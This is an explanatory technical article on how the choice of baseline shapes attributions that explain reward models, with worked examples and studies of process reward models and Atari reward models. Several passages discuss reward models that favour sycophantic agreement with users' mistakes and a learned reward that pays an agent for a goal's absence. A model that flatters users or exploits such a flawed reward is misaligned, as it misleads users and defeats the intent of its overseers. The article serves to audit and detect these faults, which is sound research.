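# Choosing the baseline when explaining what a reward model rewards

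## Why explaining a reward needs a comparison

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a reward function scores the action, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game by hand because the rules determine who won, but nobody can write down what makes an answer helpful, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to supply the score. A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to a state, a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) or a response, as a proxy for human judgement or task success.

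A chatbot's reward model $R$ takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) writes it as a function from prompt–response pairs to real numbers. Developers usually fit it to comparisons in which a person marks the better of two replies to the same prompt. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, fitting $R$ so that, for a given prompt, the probability of reply $y$ beating reply $y'$ equals $\sigma(R(y) - R(y'))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability.

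In robotics, a reward model's input is often a picture. The model in *Large Reward Models* (2026) takes camera frames of a robot stacking a can on a cube or opening a drawer, and returns a progress score. Its developers used the scores to choose which recorded attempts a robot policy should imitate. Using a general-purpose vision-language model's scores for the same recordings lowered the robot's success rate by 11.6 percentage points on the can task and 28.4 on the drawer task, so a poor reward model can make a policy worse.

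Other reward models score trajectories. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes one for data-analysis agents, which scores each step based on everything the agent did before it, then adds up or averages the step scores. An outcome reward scores only the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but do not identify which step caused the success or failure.

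### Auditing a reward before training on it

The main reason to explain a reward model is to find out what it rewards before anyone trains a policy on it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made this case in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, which they believed was the first work to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. They borrow an example from driving, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever a human driver brakes. A system that learns its reward from watching the driver may learn to reward braking while the light is on, though the light is not why the driver braked. A policy trained on that reward would probably be unsafe.

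If an observer trains a policy and watches what it does instead of examining the reward, and the policy fails, the observer cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or the training algorithm failed to find a good policy for a sound reward. Michaud and colleagues also expect objectives to stay simpler than the behaviour that serves them. For example, a passenger in a strange city can predict arriving at the airport without being able to predict the driver's turns. They caution that some changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged, so a map of what affects the reward can include features that make no difference to behaviour.

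Flattery is a good test case because real reward models have this fault. Researchers call it sycophancy and often measure it as agreement with a user's mistake. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard, using only questions on which each model scored the right answer highest. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt, the models' preferences followed it between about 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

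Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed that such a fault can be detected before training and used to predict its effects. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then drew several new replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more replies made the kept reply more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

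A reward for agreement is not always a defect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, and that many of the largest margins occurred where agreement was appropriate. The labels don't help distinguish appropriate from inappropriate agreement. As *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes, they record which reply won but not why. It also reports that a reward fitted to judgements guided by a written constitution put a positive weight on sycophancy, which the constitution discourages.

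### The comparison inside every attribution

Suppose a reply earns a reward of 4 and someone asks how much of that is due to flattery. The question can't be answered until the person says what the reply would have been without the flattery. The alternative might be the same reply with the compliment cut, an empty reply, or whatever the chatbot usually writes.

People's everyday explanations also make comparisons. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed social-science research on how people explain things. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites his finding that an explanation always has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) say that blaming a cause means comparing the outcome with one in which the cause was absent.

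An attribution is a number for each part of an input, saying how much that part raised or lowered the output relative to a baseline. The parts may be patches of an image, steps of a trajectory, words, or properties of a whole reply. The baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that stands for a part being absent. Writing $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline, what an attribution divides up is

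$$R(x) - R(x').$$

Changing the baseline changes both the total to be attributed and each feature's share of it. Merrick and Taly (2019) concluded in *The Explanation Game* that the person asking must choose the baseline deliberately, as part of the question. A student who wants to know why an essay got a B+ learns more from comparing it with essays that got an A− than with all the essays. Merrick and Taly tested this on a loan default model that gave one rejected applicant a risk score of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, the applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, the same three received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that credit score and income played no part in the rejection.

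### Three tools for dividing the difference

Ablation is the simplest. It replaces one part of the input with a blank or null value and records how the output changes:

$$\text{ablation}_i = R(x) - R(x \text{ with part } i \text{ set to } x'_i).$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, used the version of ablation that sets one feature at a time to zero. They also slid grey squares of different sizes over a photograph. The resulting map picked out the main subject only when the squares were large, because small squares leave enough of an object visible that the output barely changes. A related problem arises when features work together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Setting either input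 to zero lowers the output by 1, so ablation credits each input with the full output, and the credits add up to 2.

The Shapley value avoids the double counting. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, and here the parts of the input are the players. Start from the baseline and switch the parts to their actual values one at a time, in some order, noting how much the reward changes as each part arrives. Then repeat for every possible order and average. With $n$ parts, and $v(S)$ for the reward when the parts in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values,

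$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where the sum runs over all orders $\pi$ and $S_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts that arrive before $i$. For $x_1 x_2$ against a baseline of (0, 0), whichever input arrives second collects the full 1, and each arrives second half the time, so each gets 1/2. An exact calculation needs the reward of every subset of parts, $2^n$ in all, so in practice people sample random orders.

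Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, suits inputs that vary continuously, such as pixel values or the vectors by which a language model represents words. A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one input. Taken at $x$ alone it can mislead, because the output may have levelled off. Their example is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, though the input is plainly responsible for the output. Integrated gradients therefore averages the slope along the straight path from baseline to input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

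$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial R\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of points on the path; the inventors needed between 20 and 300 evaluations.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value often agree, but not always. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

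Both satisfy completeness, the property that attributions add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = R(x) - R(x').$$

Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, is useful for checking the arithmetic. If the credits don't add up to the right total, the approximation of the integral used too few points. But completeness can't help check the choice of baseline because it holds for any baseline, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) notes. In Sarpong and Commey's example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the integrated-gradients credits from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), and both pairs satisfy completeness.

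The best-known argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only way to share out a game's value that satisfies four reasonable axioms, including completeness. But this theorem also leaves the baseline open, because it applies only once someone has defined the game, which includes deciding what an absent part looks like. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several ways of deciding this and found that the attributions differed enough to make the uniqueness result, in their word, "meaningless".

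### Where the baseline comes from

People who explain reward models have used or proposed five kinds of baseline:

- A fixed neutral input, such as a black image, a row of zeros or an empty reply, which works only if the model treats it as neutral.
- A blurred or edited state, which keeps most of the scene and removes or alters one thing in it.
- Samples from data, so that a missing part takes the values it has in other recorded inputs and the credits average over many comparisons.
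- A targeted rewrite, which changes one property of a reply or trajectory and keeps the rest as close as possible to the original.
- What the policy would otherwise have done, drawn from its own likely alternatives in the same situation.

### One flattering reply, explained three times

Take a reward model that scores a reply on two properties. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $a$ be 1 if the reply flatters the user and 0 if not. The reward is

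$$R = 2c + a + ca.$$

A correct answer alone earns a reward of 2, flattery alone earns 1, and a reply with both earns a bonus of 1 on top of their sum. The bonus is included because correctness and flattery are hard to separate in real reward models. Fein and colleagues could not remove the preference for users' wrong answers without also weakening agreement with their right ones or introducing some other drawback. The reply to explain is correct and flattering, so $R = 4$.

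A blank reply, with $c = 0$ and $a = 0$, scores 0 as the baseline. Adding correctness raises the score by 2 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added after flattery, because the bonus requires both, so its average contribution is 2.5. Flattery adds 1 if it is first and 2 if it is second, an average of 1.5. The credits are therefore (2.5, 1.5), which sum to 4. Integrated gradients gives the same credits if $c$ and $a$ can vary continuously between 0 and 1, because the slope in $c$ is $2 + a$, which averages 2.5 along the path, and the slope in $a$ is $1 + c$, which averages 1.5. Ablation gives 3 and 2, which sum to 5 instead of 4 because removing either property also removes the bonus, so the bonus is counted twice.

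If the baseline is a collection of replies in which each property appears half the time, independently of the other, there are four equally common kinds of reply to compare with. Merrick and Taly proved that when the baseline is a distribution, the Shapley credits are the average of the credits against each member.

- Against a reply that is neither correct nor flattering, the credits are (2.5, 1.5), as before.
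- Against one that flatters but is wrong, they are (3, 0), since only correctness differs.
- Against one that is correct and plain, they are (0, 2).
- Against one that is already correct and flattering, they are (0, 0).

The average is (1.375, 0.875). It sums to 2.25, which is 4 minus the collection's average reward of 1.75.

Finally, we can compare the reply with what the policy would usually have written. Suppose the policy always flatters and is right half the time. The credits are (3, 0) against its wrong replies and (0, 0) against its right ones, which match the reply exactly, so the average credits are (1.5, 0).

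| Baseline | Average reward of the baseline | Difference to divide | Credit for correctness | Credit for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Data, each property half the time | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.375 | 0.875 |
| Policy that always flatters | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The bottom row gives flattery no credit, although removing the flattery from this reply lowers the reward from 4 to 2. The arithmetic is correct. The row explains why this reply scored better than the policy's usual reply, and flattery cannot be the reason because every usual reply contains it. But the row would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the reward model encourages flattery, and the more thoroughly a policy has learned to flatter, the less credit flattery gets.

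The zero does carry some information about training. Shapira and colleagues proved that when a policy starts to optimise a reward weakly, with strength $\beta$, the share of replies showing some behaviour changes by about $\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$. Here $p$ is the share that already show it and $\Delta$ is how much more reward those replies get on average. In the example, $\Delta$ is 1.5 if a reply has a 50% chance of being correct whether or not it flatters. For a policy that always flatters, $p = 1$ and the formula gives no change, because the share can't go any higher. For a policy that flatters one time in ten the change is $0.135\beta$, and for one that flatters half the time it is $0.375\beta$. The reward model is the same in all three cases. Using it to train a new policy that flatters less often would teach that policy to flatter more, which the bottom row of the table doesn't show.

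### The other meaning of "baseline"

In reinforcement learning, "baseline" has an older meaning. It is a number that many training algorithms subtract from the return, the total reward of a trajectory, before deciding how strongly to reinforce an action. The number is usually an estimate of the average return from the current situation. As long as it does not depend on the action taken, subtracting it makes the update less noisy without changing the expected update. An attribution baseline is instead an input, or a set of inputs, that the reward model must score to produce a number to subtract.

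The two senses overlap when the attribution baseline is the policy's own behaviour. In the flattery example, the replies the policy might have written have an average reward of 2.5, which a reinforcement learning algorithm could subtract from the reply's reward. The remaining 1.5 is called the reply's advantage. The training algorithm uses it to weight the entire reply, while an attribution splits it between correctness and flattery. Splitting it requires comparing the reply, part by part, with actual alternative replies. Many algorithms use a separate network to estimate the average directly, and an estimate of 2.5 doesn't show whether the usual reply was flattering.

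## Fixed neutral inputs: zeros, black images and padding tokens

The simplest baseline is one fixed input that represents the absence of content in every comparison. It might be a black image, a row of zeros or a padding token, the filler that brings texts to equal length when a language model processes several at once. A fixed baseline doesn't depend on the data or the policy. This was an advantage in the flattery example, because flattery's credit relative to the blank reply was 1.5 no matter how often the policy flattered.

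### The case for one neutral input

Two people who explain the same reward against the same black image get the same attributions, because neither has to sample comparison inputs. Fixed baselines also take less compute. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that they tend to need fewer samples than distributions before the attributions stabilize.

The more important argument, which Sundararajan and colleagues made when they introduced integrated gradients in 2017, is about how to read the result. They credit earlier work with noticing that attributions need a reference point. By completeness, if the output at the baseline is about zero, the attributions add up to about $R(x)$, so a reader can ignore the baseline and treat them as shares of the output. In one of their examples, a network predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. With every atom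 and atom pair set to zero as the baseline, bonded pairs accounted for 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs for −3%. Such percentages make sense only if the baseline's score is close to zero.

The signs of attributions are also easier to read if the model's output at the baseline is neutral. A positive attribution then means that a part of the input pushed the output above neutral, and a negative one means that it pushed the output below.

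Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline for pictures because it is a valid input that people see as showing nothing. For text, they recommended an all-zero vector. This vector doesn't correspond to any word, but they argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word. In a translation model, they zeroed the vectors of all tokens except the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

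Ancona and colleagues gave another reason for using zeros. A typical network repeatedly multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases and applies a simple function. If the biases are all zero and the function maps zero to zero, an all-zero input produces an output of zero. Real networks have biases, but Ancona and colleagues found that the output is often near zero anyway, so they considered the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary".

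A zero baseline is least arbitrary when zero means having none of something, because its meaning is then clear. In one illustration, an investor puts \$100,000 into an investment that returns 1.05 times the money and \$1,000 into another that returns ten times. Against a baseline of investing nothing, the first gets credit for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second for \$10,000.

### SPRM: scoring reasoning steps against a row of zeros

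A recent method for training process reward models depends on the argument about signs. In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) wanted to label individual steps of mathematical reasoning without paying people or asking another model to judge them. They started with 220,000 worked solutions and used only whether each solution's final answer was right.

A language model first converted the question and every step into vectors of 2,560 numbers. Bao and colleagues then trained a small network, which they call a value function, to predict the probability of a correct final answer from the whole row of vectors. The training gave it no information about which steps were good, so they applied integrated gradients to the value function, moving in 64 increments from a row of all-zero vectors to the actual solution. A step's credit is the sum of the attributions over the 2,560 numbers in its vector.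 Steps with positive credit get the label 1 and all others get 0, and these labels train the process reward model.

By completeness, the credits, including one for the question, add up to $v(X) - v(B)$, where $v$ is the value function, $X$ the solution's row of vectors and $B$ the row of zeros. The labels keep only the sign of each credit, so they depend heavily on $v(B)$. If $v(B)$ is 0.5, the credits add up to +0.4 for a solution with a predicted 90% chance of success and −0.3 for one with a 20% chance. If $v(B)$ were 0.95, both totals would be negative, and the labels would tend to mark steps as bad even in solutions with a high predicted chance of success. Bao and colleagues therefore defined an uninformative baseline as one with an output near 0.5. The all-zero vectors consistently gave outputs close to 0.5, while vectors of random noise gave less stable outputs.

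Bao and colleagues also considered a row shifted by one step, in which each step starts from the vector of the step before it. They rejected it, though it seems a natural way to isolate what each step adds, because the credits would divide up the difference between the solution and a shifted copy of itself, which is not what they mean by a step's contribution. The shifted row is already most of a solution, and the value function can assign it any probability.

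The division also has to include the question. On ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step in a solution and recognising when there is none, the labels gave a combined score of 50.2 out of 100. When Bao and colleagues left the question out, the score dropped to 36.1. They think this happened because any mismatch at the question was then assigned to the first reasoning step.

They then filtered the labels by ablating each step, which meant replacing its vector with zeros and adjusting the result for the step's interactions with up to three earlier steps. They kept a label only if this result had the same sign as the integrated-gradients credit. This filter raised the score to 55.4. It can catch errors that come from the path or from interactions between steps, but it cannot reveal a bad baseline because both calculations use the same zero vector.

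The finished model, which also uses a second kind of score, reached 60.0, against 55.0 for the best of the other open process reward models in the comparison. Labelling the data also took relatively little compute. Bao and colleagues estimate about 12.3 trillion arithmetic operations per solution, including 49 billion for the attribution. Labelling by generating 32 continuations would take 393 trillion. These results support the labelling method as a whole. The case for zeros over noise is based on the output at the baseline, not on a comparison of process reward models trained with each.

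### P2T: replacing one token at a time

SPRM keeps only the sign of each credit, while Process-to-Token (P2T) keeps only the size. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents P2T, which starts with an existing process reward model that gives one score to a step that may contain hundreds of tokens. P2T is meant to divide that score among the tokens so that training can reinforce some more than others.

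They define a token's influence $I_i$ by ablation, with a "null" token as the replacement. Calculating this exactly would mean running the reward model once for every token. With $E$ for the vectors of all the tokens, $e_i$ for the vector of token $i$ and $e_\varnothing$ for the null token's, Wu and colleagues estimate it from the slope of the reward at the actual text:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^{\top}(e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

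One forward pass and one backward pass through the reward model give the slopes for every token at once. Each token's weight $w_i$ is the absolute value of its influence, divided by the sum of those absolute values over the step. Its reward is then the step's reward $R_s$ plus an extra share,

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s,$$

where $\eta$ is usually 0.5.

If a step has a reward of 1 and three tokens with influences of +0.6, −0.3 and +0.1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tokens receive 1.30, 1.15 and 1.05. The second token receives more than the third, even though the second lowered the step's score and the third raised it. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the signs, which would give the second token 0.85. Training with it produced a mean accuracy of 52.6%, compared with 53.8% for the unsigned version. They suggest that positive and negative influences within a step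 do not balance, and leave a better use of the signs to later work.

The study's test of four null tokens is its most useful part for choosing a baseline. For each token, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, and measured its mean accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
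| Step reward added, equal for every token in the step | 50.6 |
| Step reward redistributed, end-of-turn token as null | 50.3 |
| Step reward redistributed, all-zero vector as null | 51.4 |
| Step reward redistributed, average vector of the vocabulary as null | 52.5 |
| Step reward redistributed, padding token as null | 53.8 |

Redistribution with the padding token scored 3.2 points higher than the step reward alone. With the end-of-turn token, which marks the end of a speaker's turn in a conversation, it scored 0.3 points lower. The gap between the best and worst null tokens is therefore 3.5 points, about as large as the whole benefit of redistribution. The table gives one figure per null token and no spread across repeated training runs, so the order of the middle two could easily change, and the 0.3-point drop is too small to show that the end-of-turn token does harm.

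Wu and colleagues explain the ranking by how neutral each null token is to the reward model. The end-of-turn token marks a completed response, which is what the model learned to score, so putting it in the middle of a sentence adds a signal instead of removing one. The padding token separates documents in the model's early training but almost never appears inside reasoning. The zero vector and the vocabulary average carry no such signal, but they are artificial vectors that never appeared in training, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the slope-based estimate is less reliable for them.

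The explanation for the end-of-turn token is persuasive, and it fits Sundararajan and colleagues' decision to leave sentence markers in place when they zeroed everything else. The explanation for the artificial vectors is more doubtful, because P2T never runs the reward model on a text that contains a null token. It takes the slope at the real text and uses the null token's vector only to decide how far and in which direction to follow that slope. An unfamiliar vector can make the estimate a poor guide to the effect of an actual replacement, but the reward model's odd outputs for that vector never enter the training reward. The ranking might equally reflect how far each null vector lies from the vectors of ordinary words, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

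It also tests neutrality only partly, because P2T ignores signs. A null token can do well if it picks out the influential tokens, even if the resulting explanation is wrong about which of them helped. A gain in training accuracy is indirect evidence that an explanation is correct, since a wrong division of the reward might still help a policy learn.

### When the fixed value carries a meaning

The end-of-turn token illustrates a more general objection, that a value chosen to mean "nothing" may already mean something to the model. People first studied this problem in photographs. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels no credit because they match the baseline. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrated this on an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In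 a similar test, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that when a network recognised a killer whale, the explanation left the whale's black parts unmarked.

Ablation and the Shapley value both give black pixels no credit against a black baseline, because replacing a black pixel with a black pixel changes nothing. If a reward model scored images of a black robot gripper closing on a can, the gripper's black pixels would get no credit, even if the whole reward depended on them.

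The distortion also affects pixels that are dark but not black. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that credit depends on distance from the baseline. On the usual brightness scale, a white pixel is 255 units from black and a dark one only a few, so the method tends to overstate bright regions and understate dark ones.

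The meaning of "zero" depends on how the image is encoded. Ancona and colleagues rescaled images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1, which made their zero baseline a middle grey. When they explained why a network had recognised the digit 0, integrated gradients gave high credit to the empty space inside the loop, which is a sensible clue because a 0 has a hole in it. If they had used the background value as the baseline, those pixels would have received no credit.

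*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges that Sundararajan and colleagues knew about the blind spot. One can defend it as part of what a baseline is, since an explanation should not mark black pixels as important if black stands for missing information. This defence works for the dark border of a photograph but not for the killer whale, whose black skin is information the network may well have used.

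Changing the colour only moves the blind spot, because a white baseline hides white objects. The same article considers using the valid image farthest from the input, which changes every pixel, but that image contains a lot of information about the input and so doesn't represent absence. Deng and colleagues consider shifting every pixel by the same amount. This treats all pixels equally, but it usually leaves the model's output almost unchanged, so there is little difference to divide among the pixels. Random noise leaves small, scattered blind spots wherever a noise pixel happens to match the image. Averaging over many noise images smooths these out, but the baseline is then no longer a single fixed image.

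*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also gives a starker, medical example, in which a model predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar, and the baseline is all zeros. A patient with a blood sugar of zero would be dying, but blood sugar would get an attribution of zero because it matches the baseline. Explanations for healthy patients would also be misleading, because their normal blood sugar would appear to greatly reduce their risk when compared with a fatal level.

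Similarly, a reward model trained on people's preferences may score an empty chatbot reply like a refusal or a failure. Almost any text would then get credit for being better than no reply.

According to Ancona and colleagues, the difficulty arises because networks cannot leave an input out. Something has to fill the slot, and if it is a legitimate value, the network cannot distinguish it from a real input with the same value. With text, a padding token or a zero vector partly avoids this problem because neither normally occurs inside a reply, but the model has had little or no training on such inputs.

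### Checking that the output is neutral

Defenders of fixed baselines can reply that analysts can test a baseline by running the model on it. Sundararajan and colleagues told developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero, and Bao and colleagues checked that theirs was near 0.5. The check takes one run of the model and would catch some of the worst mistakes. For example, a model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous should give a high risk to a patient whose measurements are all zero, and the analyst would then know not to use that baseline.

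Checking that the baseline scores close to zero would not catch the problem with black pixels. A black image can pass this check for "killer whale" and still hide the black parts of the whale, because subtracting the baseline from the input leaves zero at those pixels, whatever the model outputs for the baseline.

A near-zero score also doesn't show that the baseline is empty. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope can make it score zero for "elephant". The image is still full of detail, so if it were the baseline, the explanation of an elephant photograph would partly describe the microscope. They therefore asked that the baseline also convey "a complete absence of signal". A person has to judge whether it does, because the model's output cannot confirm this.

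Both of their suggestions for images, black and random noise, may fail in another way. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) accepts that both have near-zero scores but argues that they are outliers for most trained networks. A network's output on an image unlike its training data is weak evidence of what the network treats as normal or absent.

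In some networks, the neutral output results from the arithmetic alone. The network without biases that Ancona and colleagues describe returns zero for an all-zero input whatever its weights are, even before training. A similar effect may explain part of SPRM's result. Its value function passes a single number through $\sigma$ as its last step, and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If that number is close to zero when the input is zero vectors, the output will be close to 0.5 whether or not the network has learned to treat them as uninformative.

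The neutral prediction depends on how often solutions in the training data are correct. If only 30% were correct, someone who knew nothing about a particular solution should predict 0.3 rather than 0.5. Bao and colleagues use this kind of reference for SPRM's second score, which is the success rate of similar steps in other solutions minus the average success rate of the whole dataset. So the two halves of the same process reward model can have different neutral points.

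The check is also not enough for methods that use the sign of each part's credit, because it covers only the output for the whole baseline. Suppose a value function starts at 0.5 and adds a contribution from each of two steps. A zero vector contributes +0.3 in the first position and −0.3 in the second, so the baseline's output is exactly 0.5. If both steps of a solution contribute +0.1, the prediction is 0.7. The first step's credit is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and the second's is 0.1 + 0.3 = +0.4. These add up to 0.2, as completeness requires, but two equally good steps have received opposite labels. SPRM's filter would keep both labels, because replacing either step with zeros gives the same credits.

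Scoring the whole baseline is even less informative for P2T, which replaces one token and keeps the rest of the response, so the null token has to be neutral in the middle of real reasoning. A more direct check would insert padding tokens into ordinary responses and measure whether the reward model's score changes.

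## Blurred images and hand-edited states

Covering part of a photograph with a grey square adds a colour and four edges to the image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) warn in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that such a square might make a classifier more confident that the photograph contains an elephant. Blurring the region adds much less. It preserves the region's overall colour and the scene's layout but hides exactly where small things are. If a reward model receives several video frames at once, blurring also hides how things move between them.

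### Blurring one region at a time

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, proposed blur as a way to delete information from an image. They argued that an explanation's meaning depends on what the changes to the input mean, so they wanted changes that resemble plausible imaging effects. They tried filling a region with an average colour, filling it with random noise, and blurring it. An algorithm searched for the smallest deletion that would make a classifier's score drop sharply. With a constant colour, the search sometimes exploited quirks of the network. In one photograph, it drew sharp artificial marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. Blur made such marks harder to produce because it does not easily create sharp contrasts, though Fong and Vedaldi also had to force the deleted regions to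 be smooth.

Greydanus and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that play Atari video games. They make a blurred copy $A$ of a frame $I$, then blend it into the original around one chosen pixel:

$$I' = (1-M)\odot I + M\odot A.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $M$ is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 with distance. The method runs the network on both frames and records $\tfrac12\,(V(I)-V(I'))^2$, where $V$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward. Repeating this every five pixels gives a heat map, often called a saliency map. Replacing $V$ with a reward model $R$ gives a map of which parts of the frame affect the reward.

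Each point on the map is a separate ablation with its own comparison image, so the values do not satisfy completeness. Squaring also removes the sign, so a bright spot shows that blurring there changed the reward, but not whether the reward rose or fell.

To test the method, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's next move. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps highlighted the pixels only for the agents that could use them. Among 31 students, the share who picked the control agent as the more robust player rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. The test was fair because the right answer was known in advance, but it was easy for blur, which erases small, sharp marks more effectively than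 it erases other features.

### The ball and the scoreboard

Michaud and colleagues applied this method to learned rewards in 2020. They trained networks to predict the reward in Atari games from four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 grey pixels. The true reward was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise. They used a blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the predicted reward depended mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine shooting game, it depended mostly on the score display, because Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward and the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. Breakout updates the display one step after the reward, too late for the network to use it in predicting that reward.

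Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen and reran the same reward models. The Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier, as the maps had suggested. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking map, although it covers only two games and reward models trained on the true reward instead of human judgements.

They also trained policies on the learned rewards and measured how much true reward the policies earned.

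| Game | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The noisy Seaquest reward still trained a policy that did better than random play, and relative to the true reward it did no worse than the reward with the score visible. As Michaud and colleagues had cautioned, a disturbed output does not necessarily mean a worse policy. All the learned rewards still did much worse than the true reward.

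Michaud and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and two other methods, and found that they performed poorly. They give no scores and do not name their baselines, so this is weak evidence against integrated gradients or Shapley values.

### A reward for the goal's absence

The most instructive example is a much simpler grid of 11 by 11 pixels, in which an agent moves to a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward model receives one image from before the move and one from after it.

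Because single pixels matter in this world, Michaud and colleagues used plain gradients here instead of blur. The gradients were large for the picture after the move and small for the picture before it. This was odd, because an agent standing on the goal hides it, and only the earlier picture shows where the goal was. They guessed that the model had learned a shortcut, returning 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. They tested the guess by drawing pictures that would never occur in the game:

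- With the goal deleted and nothing to reach, the reward was about 1. It should have been 0.
- With two goals and the agent on one of them, the reward was about 0. It should have been 1.
- With many goals added, the reward was negative. It should again have been 1.

The model had learned to penalise visible goals, so it rewarded a picture for having none.

Blur would probably have missed this. When the agent has just covered the goal, the reward is 1 because no goal is visible. Blurring empty floor leaves it unchanged, so the map would not show that the goal's absence matters. In a picture with a visible goal, blurring the goal might hide it and raise the reward, so the map would mark the goal. But squaring the change removes its sign, so an auditor would probably take the mark as reassurance that the model rewards reaching the goal. The result of deleting the goal by hand is hard to misread,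 because the model gives full reward when there is no goal to reach.

A policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new version of the world with two goals. Reaching a goal there earned about 0 and everything else earned slightly less, and that difference was enough to teach the right behaviour. Michaud and colleagues say the fault would matter in a world where touching some object made every goal disappear, because the learned reward would lead the agent straight to that object.

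Editing states by hand takes longer than making maps, and someone has to think of the edits. Michaud and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses and edits to test them. In the gridworld, the gradient map hinted at what the model was computing, but only the edits showed it.

### What blur leaves visible

A blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, so blur changes a pixel only if its neighbours differ from it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that a blurred baseline therefore favours sharp detail. The killer whale's black skin got no credit with a black baseline. A blurred baseline can give credit to the border between black and white skin, but it still gives very little to the middle of a large black area.

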